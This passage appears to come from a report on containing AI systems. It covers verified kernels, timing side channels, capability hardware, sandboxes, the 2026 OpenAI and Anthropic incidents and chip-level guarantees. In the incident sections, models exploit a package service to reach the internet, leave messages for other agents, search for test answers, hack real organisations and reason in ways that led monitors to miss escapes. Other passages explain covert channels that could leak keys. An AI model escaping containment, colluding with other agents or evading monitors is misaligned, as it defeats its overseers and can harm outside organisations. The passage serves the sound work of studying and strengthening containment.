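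Low then cannot tell whether High has done anything at all. For containment, High is the AI's program and Low is everything else.

Suppose the system numbers files in the order they are created and tells each program the numbers of its own files. Low creates file 1, High creates file 2, and Low creates file 3. Without High's command, Low's second file would have been number 2. The machine therefore fails the test, and High can send Low a bit by choosing whether to create a file. If the system keeps a separate count for each program, Low's second file is number 2 whether or not High creates one.

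There are infinitely many command sequences, so the proof checks single steps instead. Two states count as alike if Low's next file number is the same in both. It is enough to show that Low sees the same thing in any two alike states, that a command from High always leads to a state like the one before it, and that two alike states remain alike after the same command from Low. Induction then extends the result to sequences of any length. With the shared count, the condition on High's commands fails because each file High creates changes the number Low will get next.

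Noninterference allows Low to influence High as long as High cannot influence Low, which amounts to a data diode in software. An AI system that influences nothing is useless, so in practice the goal is noninterference everywhere except through a named channel, such as a queue of answers that other equipment meters.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 is a *microkernel*. It keeps only the part of an operating system that needs full control of the processor, about 10,000 lines of code, and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. Programs hold *capabilities*, which are tokens in the kernel's keeping that each name an object and what the holder may do with it. A program without a capability for a piece of memory has no way to ask for it.

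On 29 July 2009, the seL4 team completed the proof of *functional correctness*, which shows that the kernel's C code does only what its specification permits. This rules out crashes and many familiar security holes, but a specification can still permit leaks. Later proofs showed that the kernel stops programs from changing data without authority (integrity) and from learning it without authority (confidentiality, proved in 2013). Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes the 2013 result as the first proof of information-flow security for the source code of a general-purpose kernel. On two processor architectures, a further proof covers the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in 2026.

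The confidentiality proof compares two runs that start in the same state except for a secret that High holds. If Low cannot tell the runs apart, no information has passed from High to Low. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison et al., 2023) explains why functional correctness does not guarantee this. For example, a specification intended for a random number generator might require only that a function return an integer. Code that returns High's secret, also an integer, would satisfy it. The seL4 team avoided this problem by removing from the specification every free choice whose outcome a program could observe. The proof also relies on a scheduler that gives each group of programs, called a *domain*, fixed slices of time in a fixed order, because a domain that could end its turn early could signal by doing so.

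Besides intact hardware, seL4's proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that caches are managed correctly. They also assume that any device other than the processor either does not access memory directly or does so correctly. GPUs access memory directly, so the proofs apply to a machine with a GPU only if somebody also verifies the software that controls it. The proofs also cover only a single processor core, while the servers that run large models have dozens. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) lists verification for several cores as still in progress.

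Nobody can therefore run a large model on seL4 today and rely on the 2013 theorem. The kernel is better suited to a small machine beside the model, such as the one that enforces the cap on outgoing data.

Errors turn up in the parts that the proofs don't cover. A 2026 release of seL4 mainly fixed problems in unverified configurations. It followed an audit of the unproved code in verified configurations. According to the seL4 Foundation, Anthropic had reported a number of the problems. An attacker would look in the same places, which is a practical reason to publish the list of assumptions and keep it short.

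Another gap lies between the kernel and the programs above it. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) points out that the seL4 team proved the code correct against an abstract specification, but never proved that this specification provides the guarantees the manual gives programmers. A proof about a program running on seL4 has to assume those guarantees. The missing proofs are hardest for calls that make one program wait for another, and in July 2026 Sison had nearly finished them for a few cases.

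### Spectre and Meltdown

The omission of timing became much more serious in January 2018. A processor keeps recently used data in a *cache*, a small, fast memory on the chip. The instruction set, the official description of what the processor does, specifies results but not how fast the processor produces them. A program with a clock can measure this speed. It fills the cache with its own data, lets another program run, and then times its own reads. Slow reads reveal which parts of the cache the other program used. The two programs don't need to share any files or memory. The confidentiality proof remains valid because its model contains no clock.

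Researchers had known about such leaks for more than a decade. Until 2018, however, they seemed possible only if the program holding the secret was designed to leak it or if its own instructions used memory in a pattern that depended on the secret.

Spectre and Meltdown showed that a program could read data belonging to other programs or the kernel through traces left in the processor's cache. Processors predict which way a program will go next and start executing those steps early. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results but don't undo the changes to the cache. In a Spectre attack, the attacker causes wrong predictions in another program. The processor then briefly carries out steps that the program's own logic forbids, such as reading past the end of a list, and the cache retains a trace of what it read. Meltdown exploited processors, including most Intel models of the time,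 that briefly worked with data from the kernel's memory before enforcing the rule against reading it. Changes to operating systems and later chips largely fixed Meltdown. Spectre is harder to eliminate because it exploits prediction itself, and processors would be much slower without prediction.

A program can therefore leak a secret even if none of its code is malicious. Buckley and colleagues conclude that inspecting programs cannot rule out such leaks, so the operating system has to close the channel. An AI system trying to send a message has an easier task than a Spectre attacker, because the sender is cooperating. It needs only an accomplice, or a program it can influence, that takes turns with it on the same processor.

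### Time protection

In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge, Yarom and colleagues argued that operating systems should protect time as they already protect memory. Any hardware state that affects speed must either belong to one domain alone or be reset to a fixed condition before the next domain runs.

The kernel can divide the larger caches between domains. The physical address of a piece of data determines which part of the cache can hold it, so the kernel can allocate memory so that two domains never compete for the same part. Engineers call this *cache colouring*. The small caches beside the core and the circuits that predict branches can't be divided this way, so the kernel has to clear them every time it switches domains. Clearing takes longer when the outgoing program has left more data that hasn't been written back to memory, and the delay could reveal this to the next program. The kernel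 therefore always waits until the longest possible clearing time has passed. Each domain also gets its own copy of the kernel, because the kernel's code leaves traces in the cache too.

Ge and colleagues built this into seL4 and closed most of the channels they measured, but the x86 and Arm chips they used had no instruction for clearing some of the prediction circuits, and software cannot make up for that. Researchers at ETH Zürich and the University of New South Wales then added an instruction called fence.t to an open-source RISC-V processor. It resets all of this state and waits for a set time. Adding it enlarged the processor by 0.4%, and running it took no longer than clearing the innermost data cache, which the kernel had to do anyway.

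On that processor, Buckley and colleagues tested a leak through the kernel's code. The sending program made a system call to send a one and did nothing to send a zero, while the receiver timed the same call. When the two shared a kernel, the channel carried 9.6 thousandths of a bit per use. Leaking a 256-bit key would take about 27,000 uses, or less than half a minute at a thousand uses a second. With separate kernels, the measurement fell to 0.1 thousandths of a bit, which is what chance alone would produce in a sample of that size. The test could not have detected a leak smaller than this, so the result supports the design but does not prove it.

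*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) proposes a proof that relies on a contract with the hardware and needs to establish only what the duration of an operation can depend on. If the duration depends on nothing that High can change, High cannot use it to signal, however long the operation takes. The proof therefore does not need an exact account of how long every operation takes, which manufacturers do not publish and which would be too complicated to use if they did.

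Buckley and colleagues turned this into a conditional theorem. For each domain, their model records every memory address the domain might touch, and may include some it never touches. If these addresses always lie within the domain's own share, and if the hardware divides and resets its state as the contract requires, then nothing Low observes, including the time, depends on High's secrets.

While attempting the proof, Buckley and colleagues also found a mistake in how Ge and colleagues had handled the kernel data that all domains must share. Ge and colleagues had tried to bring this data into a known cache state by reading all of it at every switch, but that is not reliable unless one knows the rule the cache uses to choose what to discard.

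The proof that seL4 satisfies the theorem's condition on addresses was unfinished in September 2026, according to *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026). The original plan changed the kernel's model in more than 125 places, and about 685 existing proofs were still broken after the first repairs. The team switched to fixing each domain's set of addresses in advance and proving that no reference points outside it. They were working on this proof for the abstract model and planned to extend it to the C code. The proof applies only to a single core and to domains that do not communicate.

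Even one-way communication can leak information in the other direction. Suppose an outside program can write messages into memory that an AI's program may only read. Reading a message moves data in the cache, and the outside program can detect this from the speed of its next write. Copying each message between separate memories avoids the leak but adds about 19% to 34% overhead per page of data, according to Sison. On a newer RISC-V research platform, the kernel can divide the cache more flexibly and clear it one part at a time. Sison's group is adding the waiting time that this clearing needs.

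Time protection does not cover physical channels such as heat, or competition for the connection between processor and memory. Operators also cannot add fence.t to ordinary x86 or Arm servers.

### Capability hardware

Some enforcement can move from the operating system into the processor. The best-developed example is CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), which a group based partly at the University of Cambridge has worked on since 2010. On an ordinary chip, a *pointer* (the address of a piece of data) is just a number, so faulty or hostile code can calculate any address. The usual memory protection isolates programs from each other, but not the parts of a single program.

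CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities that the hardware checks. Each contains an address, the limits of the region it covers and a list of permissions, and a hidden tag bit marks it as genuine. The processor refuses any access outside the limits. Code can make a capability narrower but never wider, and if it overwrites one with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag. Code that starts with a set of capabilities can therefore reach only what they cover, plus what is covered by any that other code passes to it.

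CHERI hardware would help protect the small pieces of software that containment proofs have to trust. The code that turns a model's raw text into actions is an obvious target, because the model controls every character that code receives. An operator could run the code in a compartment with access only to the text and a place to write the result. An attacker who exploited an overflow there would then gain very little.

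Researchers have produced a machine-checked proof that code on Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor, cannot widen its own authority. The proof covers the definition of the instruction set, not the circuits, so a memory fault like row-hammer could still alter the limits of a stored capability. CHERI also does not prevent timing leaks, because compartments on the same processor share caches.

### The undecidability argument

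All this work would be futile if containment were mathematically impossible, and *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) is often cited as showing that it is. The paper considers a procedure that predicts whether a program would harm humans and runs the program only if it would not.

No procedure can correctly predict for every program whether it will cause harm, because such a procedure could also be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues consider the result relevant to superintelligence because a superintelligent system could run any program, so the problem can't be restricted to a class of programs that is easier to check.

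Because real computers have finite memory, it is possible in principle to determine whether a program will finish. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must be repeating itself and will never finish. This test is impractical because even for one kilobyte of memory, the number of steps has more than 2,400 digits.

A better reply concerns the procedure itself. Nobody can predict for every program whether it will stop, yet anyone can make sure that a program stops within ten seconds by cutting the power after ten seconds. The cut works for every program because it does not depend on a prediction. In the same way, let a container receive outputs from a set A and turn each one into an effect on the world or into nothing. With P as the set of permitted effects, including no effect, one has to prove that

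effect(s, a) ∈ P, for every state s the container can reach and every output a in A.

This statement is about the container and refers to the AI only through A, the set of outputs the AI can produce. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as the seL4 team did.

The theorem still limits containers, because a machine must be able to check whether an output is in P. If the outputs include programs for other people to run, no checkable P contains exactly the harmless ones, so the container must either block some harmless programs or let some harmful ones through. A builder who wants to guarantee that no harmful program gets through has to block some harmless ones, which makes the system less useful.

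### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney's May 2026 work is the kind of proof the reply calls for, though they do not discuss Alfonseca and colleagues. They represent the AI as a procedure with no content, so Dafny's proof checker has to allow for every value of the type "action", a device programmers call *havoc*. The proof therefore covers a brilliant plan and random typing in the same way, since each is only a sequence of actions.

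The theorem connects two models of the software that carries out the agent's actions. The abstract model describes safe behaviour and little else, while the concrete model follows the real software step by step. The proof pairs states of the concrete model with states of the abstract one.

1. The two starting states form a pair.
2. From any pair, whenever the concrete model takes a step on some action, the abstract model can take a step on the same action with a corresponding effect, and the resulting states again form a pair.
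3. If the abstract step obeys the safety policy, so does the concrete step.
4. The abstract model obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.

For any sequence of actions that an AI might produce, the first two points ensure that the abstract model can match the concrete one at every step. Every abstract step is safe by the fourth point, so every concrete step is safe by the third. Computer scientists call this kind of argument *refinement*, and the functional-correctness proof of seL4 has the same basic form. A refused action counts as a step with no effect, so the theorem limits what the software does, not only what it records.

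The test case, PocketFlow, is about 100 lines long and has four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney applied the method to two agents built on it, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through an agent, and the language models that wrote the specifications and proofs used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny then translated the verified code into Python to run it.

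How much the theorem guarantees depends on the actions available to the agent. If one of them is "run this command", the agent can do in a single step whatever the command line can do, and the proof guarantees almost nothing. Moon and Varshney make this point themselves and recommend narrow interfaces.

The precise wording of the policy matters just as much. In English, the file rule is that the agent may read only inside one folder, but the published theorem requires each path to *start with* the folder's name. If this is a plain text comparison, the theorem also allows a path that starts in the folder and then leads out of it, or a path into a neighbouring folder whose name begins the same way. Another part of the software may clean up paths beforehand, but then that part belongs in the trusted base.

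The theorem also does not establish noninterference. It restricts each action but not the information an agent can convey by choosing among permitted actions. Suppose an agent may call eight approved tools and take 100 steps. Each choice can carry 3 bits, so someone who sees only the order of the calls can receive 300 bits, enough to encode a 256-bit key. An operator who wants to protect secrets as well as prevent forbidden actions needs both this kind of theorem and a proof of noninterference.

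Another assumption, effect exclusivity, is that everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the verified interface. The concrete model leaves out timing, hardware and programs running at the same time, and no proof connects it to the running Python at those levels. A fault in the Python interpreter or the operating system could let the agent bypass the interface. A kernel like seL4 with time protection could provide much of what the assumption requires, but nobody has yet combined the two proofs. How far any such proof can hold for a physical machine is a separate question.

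### The falling cost of proof

The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or roughly half a working day per line. The seL4 proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Because verification took so much work, hardly anyone verified software unless lives or state secrets depended on it.

Language models are changing this because proof suits them unusually well. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is small enough for people to examine closely, so an operator can accept a proof from an AI system that nobody trusts. In an early trial, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex steps alone but still needed an expert to manage it.

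Such agents could take over the laborious work of maintaining existing proofs. When a kernel changes, proofs about it can break and need repair even though the properties they establish still hold.

The value of a proof depends on the property it establishes. For example, a proof that a library cannot crash with a memory error would not show that the library computes the right answers or keeps one user's data from another user.

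When proofs are easy to produce, the specification becomes the weak point. A checker will reject an invalid proof, but it will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, as it did when a language model left an entry blank in one of Moon and Varshney's specifications. If the AI under containment also writes the specification, someone else has to review it skeptically. Even in PocketFlow's policy, which has only three clauses, the rule about folders needs rechecking.

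Size also remains an obstacle. Most AI agents run in sandboxes on Linux, whose source code has grown to roughly 40 million lines. At seL4's original rate, proving that code correct would take about 90,000 person-years.

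## Sandboxes for AI agents and their record

Few developers run AI agents on verified kernels. Most use a *sandbox*, a software environment that limits a program's access to files, the network and other programs. Because the underlying system has not been formally verified, the case for relying on a sandbox rests mainly on experience, which in 2026 included several serious failures.

The model usually runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation. The model's weights and the software that reads its output and passes on its instructions stay on other machines. Such a sandbox limits what an agent's actions can do, but it does not protect the weights from theft or guard against flaws in the software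 that reads the output.

### What separates the agent from the host

The lightest method uses restrictions built into the operating system. A program must use *system calls* to request anything outside its own memory from the kernel, and Linux has more than 300 of them. Before the agent's program starts, the operator tells the kernel which calls to refuse and which folders to block. This slows the program very little, and coding agents on a programmer's own laptop commonly run this way. But the whole kernel stays in the trusted base, because a flaw behind any permitted call may let the program bypass the rules. The rules are also hard to write, because overly strict ones make ordinary tools crash.

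A *container* gives a program what looks like its own computer, with separate files, network settings and list of running programs. Containers are popular because they start in under a second, run at nearly full speed and include the software their programs need. However, all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a kernel flaw like Copy Fail can undo the separation between them.

Small virtual machines avoid the shared kernel by using the processor's virtualisation hardware to give each agent its own. An agent that takes over its kernel still has to get past either the *monitor*, the program that imitates a disk and a network card for it, or the part of the host's kernel that manages virtualisation. The monitor can be small. Amazon's Firecracker monitor has about 50,000 lines of code, starts a machine in about an eighth of a second and adds roughly five megabytes of memory for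 each one. Virtual machines make it harder than containers do to share files and GPUs with the host, though an agent whose model runs elsewhere seldom needs a GPU.

*WebAssembly*, an instruction format first made for web browsers, has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection. A program can do these things only by calling functions that the host provides. If the host provides none, the program can only calculate and return a result. Every memory access must also fall within a block reserved for the program. The trusted base is the runtime that turns the instructions into machine code, plus any functions the host provides. In browser benchmarks from 2019, programs took about one and a half times as long to run as ordinary compiled versions. The inconvenience is a bigger drawback than the slowdown, because developers must recompile software for the format and many everyday tools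 do not run in it. Spectre-type leaks also remain possible when the program shares a process with its host.

Operators use an *allow-list* to restrict where an agent with network access can connect, since none of these methods does so. A relay server, or *proxy*, forwards requests to approved addresses and drops the rest. This adds little delay, but the agent gets stuck whenever it needs something that is not on the list. The trusted base includes the proxy and every approved service, so a single entry on the list can add more code to it than the virtual machine's monitor does. A service that stores what an agent sends is a storage channel in Lampson's sense, and one that fetches files on request may be able to reach places the agent cannot.

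Instructions to the agent are not a barrier. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that only the model applies such rules, so later text can override them. They examined four popular open-source agents that run on users' own computers and found that several protections failed in practice. In all four, the code controlling access to files had the same privileges as the code handling incoming messages. Operating systems separate such functions so that an attacker who takes over one does not get the other. The flaw was present even in Nvidia's NemoClaw, which wraps an existing agent in a secured runtime and so avoids the difficult job of adding security to the agent's own code.

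### What a test in a sandbox can establish

"Sandbox" also means a place to test an AI system, where containment is only part of the setup. Singh and colleagues distinguish five overlapping types of sandbox.

| Type | What a test in it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Behaviour in many repeatable situations | Whether reality matches the simulation |
| Digital twin (a model linked to data from a real machine) | How the system handles recorded conditions | Safety in use; the data link may also give attackers a way in |
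| Security range | How defences hold up against chosen attacks | Attacks nobody chose, and physical consequences |
| Agent environment | Conduct over long tasks with tools | Legal, privacy and physical effects missing from the environment |
| Regulatory sandbox | That a supervised trial followed the agreed process | Whether the technology is safe |

They argue that a result from any of these sandboxes should take a fixed form: in this sandbox, under these assumptions and with these measurements, the system had a certain property in the situations actually run. Applying the result to real use requires six kinds of assumption. The sandbox must resemble the real setting in the ways that matter, the tests must cover the relevant events, and the instruments must be able to detect a failure. Containment must hold during the test, the result must carry over to the new setting, and somebody with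 the authority to act on the records must review them.

This list treats the sandbox as an assumption of the test. Even a thousand tests of a model's programming skill reveal very little about the sandbox unless the model tried to get out. Hacking tests are different because they reward a model for finding unexpected ways through obstacles, and the sandbox is one of those obstacles. The two largest known failures both happened during hacking tests.

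### A barrier that failed

The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July, began in test sandboxes with no direct internet access. The sandboxes could connect only to an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet for installation. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The models exploited previously unknown flaws in the service, then searched for answers to the test they were taking.

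The escape was through a third-party product that the sandbox was meant to be able to reach, not through a failure of the virtual machines, so better virtual machines would not have prevented it. A preloaded package store with no internet connection of its own would have closed this route, with some inconvenience.

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but agents first reached the internet on 26 May, during training. One internal team noticed signs of this that month, but the people who handled an outage of the package service in early July did not know what those signs meant. They rebuilt the service, and agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day the rebuilt version was ready. A security alert on 19 July led to the discovery, 54 days after the first breach.

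Agents that should have been working separately had also used the service to leave messages for one another, so a way out found by one agent became available to the others. Most of the agents involved were stuck on their tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages.

Anthropic's tests had provided a warning in the spring. Testers told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape a sandbox and contact a researcher, and Futurism's *Anthropic Warns That "Reckless" Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing* reports that it succeeded. The model got online through a system meant to reach only a few predetermined services, a weakness much like the one in OpenAI's case. A later model, Mythos 5.1, used a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment during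 an outside partner's tests. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

### A barrier that was never there

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have obtained internet access. In six of these runs, across three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Irregular, an outside testing firm, supplied the environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it switched on.

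Some reports treated the two companies' cases as the same. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) calls the Anthropic case an escape, although the connection was open and the models had nothing to escape from. An open connection is still a containment failure, and the affected organisations were no better off than if the models had escaped. But the two cases need different remedies, since stronger sandbox software would not have helped Anthropic, nor would checking the settings have helped OpenAI.

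The assumptions that turned out false also differ in how easily someone could have checked them. Whether a machine has an internet connection depends on one setting, and trying to reach a few outside addresses from inside will often expose an error within seconds. But no number of trials can prove that the package service will never forward anything except package requests, because that assumption covers every possible input to a large program.

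Anthropic's first count was also incomplete, because its search had missed a set of transcripts from machines that turned out to have internet access. In September, it reported a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had accepted the models' stated belief that the systems were simulated. Closer study suggested that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it.

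In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The institute said the model had not escaped its sandbox, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The sandbox worked as configured, but the permission was too broad for this model.

### What the companies changed

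OpenAI is moving untrusted code, including software that a model's output might compromise, into more isolated sandboxes. It has also built network controls meant to ensure that a single compromised workload or supporting service cannot give access to the internet on its own. These controls address the July failure, in which the package service was a single point of weakness. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in training or evaluation. This monitoring had not covered the tests in question. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and the company acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

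Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its hacking tests, moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation and added a program that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the action runs. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now follow a set of rules:

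- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model. Testers verify this before every evaluation.
- The model under test first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and tries to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Testers confirm that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for ways round it.
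- The prompt states limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment, which may be wrong.

The attempted escape is the most useful of these for judging a barrier because it is one of the few tests of the barrier itself. Monitoring is weaker evidence because it depends on interpreting the model. Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when run on the old transcripts, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, but the live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

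Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Under the AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of yearly sales. The act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

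### Measuring whether a model tries to leave

Anthropic has since measured how often its models leave a sandbox when they can. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most could not be solved without leaving the sandbox. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside.

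| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance. The difference between the last two models could be chance, since with about 1,800 scenarios each of their figures has a sampling error of roughly 0.4 percentage points.

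These figures measure the models' conduct. The chance that an agent gets out in a given run is

P(escape) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox to make escape easy, so differences between models mainly reflect how often they use an available way out. A model that never tried to escape would score 0% even in a sandbox with no barriers. The test does not estimate how often an attempt to escape would succeed against a real barrier, which is the measure of that barrier's strength.

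Conduct also varies with the situation. In Anthropic's simulated version of the misconfigured hacking test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during its hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its conduct outside tests harder to predict.

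Better model behavior reduces risk, and a thirteenfold drop is useful. But containment, as defined here, has to hold however the system behaves, so a guarantee must assume that an attempt is certain, or P(attempt) = 1. Even at a rate of 3.1%, a million runs under similar conditions would include about 31,000 in which the model used something outside the sandbox.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a laboratory does test the barrier itself, by having a model try to escape in n separate runs, and that every attempt fails. If the true chance of escape per run is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no escape at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

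(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

A thousand runs without an escape show, with 95% confidence, that the escape rate is below about 0.3%. A laboratory could then run a million such sessions and have 3,000 escapes without contradicting that result. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million runs without an escape.

The formula also assumes that somebody would have noticed an escape. If the monitors catch only a fraction s of escapes, the bound rises to

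3 / (s × n).

If s is one half, it doubles. The 2026 record gives little reason to set s at 1, because Anthropic's first search missed an incident and OpenAI took 54 days to understand what its agents were doing.

A more serious problem is that runs are not always independent. At OpenAI, agents passed on what they had found, so another success was much more likely after the first. A bound from clean runs therefore covers only how often an agent discovers a way out, not what happens afterwards. A fault in shared equipment can also affect several runs. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's first count were repeats of one exercise and hit the same company. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular was also involved in incidents at OpenAI and Meta, so incidents at different companies may share a cause.

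Most importantly, the escape probability p depends on both the barrier and the attacker. Software may run thousands of times without an escape and still contain a flaw that a more capable model could find. Those runs don't bound a stronger model's chance of escape, so the count has to start again when one is introduced. It also has to start again after a software update or when a test gives the agent more time.

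A theorem like Moon and Varshney's applies equally to models that nobody has built yet, which the statistics leave out. But a theorem about a sandbox with the network off would have been true but useless on Irregular's machines, because their network was on.

Testing works best for checking the assumptions of a proof, such as whether a cable is unplugged or a setting has the right value, because these are facts about one machine that don't depend on how clever an adversary is. It is least reliable for claims about everything an adversary might do. An operator who cannot prove such a claim about a component can still remove the component.

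## Chips and sealed enclosures that enforce rules

Anyone who controls a machine can remove the sandbox or data cap installed on it. Rules built into the chip are harder to remove. A chip can be designed to start only approved software or to run only with a valid licence, and the rule stays with the chip when somebody sells, seizes or smuggles it. The rule's strength depends largely on how hard it is for the person holding the chip to extract a secret stored inside it.

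### How a chip refuses to run something

The basic tool these chips use is the *digital signature*. A signer has a secret private key and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to produce a signature for a file, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the file. For schemes still considered secure, there is no known practical way to produce a matching signature without the private key.

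1. At the factory, the maker writes its own public key into memory that nobody can change later. The chip also gets a private key of its own, and the maker records the matching public key.
2. When the power comes on, a small permanent program checks the maker's signature on the *firmware*, the lowest layer of replaceable software, and starts it only if the signature fits. The firmware checks the next layer in the same way. A protected counter records the newest version so far, so an attacker cannot bring back an old one with known flaws.
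3. A verifier elsewhere can ask what the chip is running by sending it a random number. The chip signs the number together with a *hash* of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. This signed statement is called *attestation*, and the random number stops the owner from replaying an old one.
4. If the verifier is satisfied, it can send the chip data, such as model weights, in a form that only this chip can decrypt. The chip can also encrypt whatever it writes to outside memory or sends along a cable.
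5. The firmware can demand a signed licence with an expiry date and stop the chip when the licence runs out.

Engineers call the permanent program and its key the *root of trust*, because every later check depends on them.

Data caps cannot stop the key to an encrypted copy of the weights from leaking, because the key is so short. If the key exists only inside approved chips, however, taking over the server around them does not reveal it.

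Attestation identifies the software that started, but does not show that it is free of flaws. It also does not stop the owner from running something else and not reporting it. Enforcement requires the start-up check or the licence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a well-known physical weakness in start-up checks. An attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes. Chip designers can make this harder by having the chip repeat the check and compare the results.

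### What confidential computing protects

*Confidential computing* applies these methods to rented machines. The processor keeps other programs, the operating system and the cloud company's administrators out of the region of memory where the customer's program runs. Arm's version can create several such regions, called realms, on one processor. *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes work on extending the protection to accelerators such as GPUs.

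Nvidia's H100 was the first widely used AI chip with this feature. It encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU and prevents the host from reading the GPU's memory. That memory stays unencrypted because it sits in the same package as the chip. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described the feature as an early release limited to a single server. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can also encrypt the links between GPUs, so a protected job can use several GPUs.

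The cost in speed depends on how much data has to be encrypted. In benchmarks from 2024, language models on a protected H100 usually lost less than 7% of their speed, and large models lost almost nothing because they spend most of their time calculating inside the GPU. Petrie and Aarne estimated what encryption would cost if the GPU's own arithmetic units had to do it. At about 75 operations per byte, a chip that performs R operations per second and moves B bytes per second spends a share

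75 × B / R

of its capacity on encryption. For an H100, this is 0.5% for the link to the host, 3% for the links to other GPUs and 11% for all traffic to its own memory. Dedicated encryption circuits reduce the burden further.

Protected execution shields a program from other customers, a compromised operating system and remote administrators, but not from flaws in the program itself. In 2025, attackers with physical access defeated several commercial designs, and the makers responded that their threat models exclude such attacks. That exclusion is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company's physical security but not all of its software. It does not help when the chip's owner is the adversary, because the owner can physically attack the chip.

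### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes flexHEG, a system designed to work even if the chips' owner is an adversary, including a state. Each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a smaller *guarantee processor* that monitors its work. The guarantee processor can sign statements about that work, such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train", without revealing anything else. It can also enforce rules by blocking the chip.

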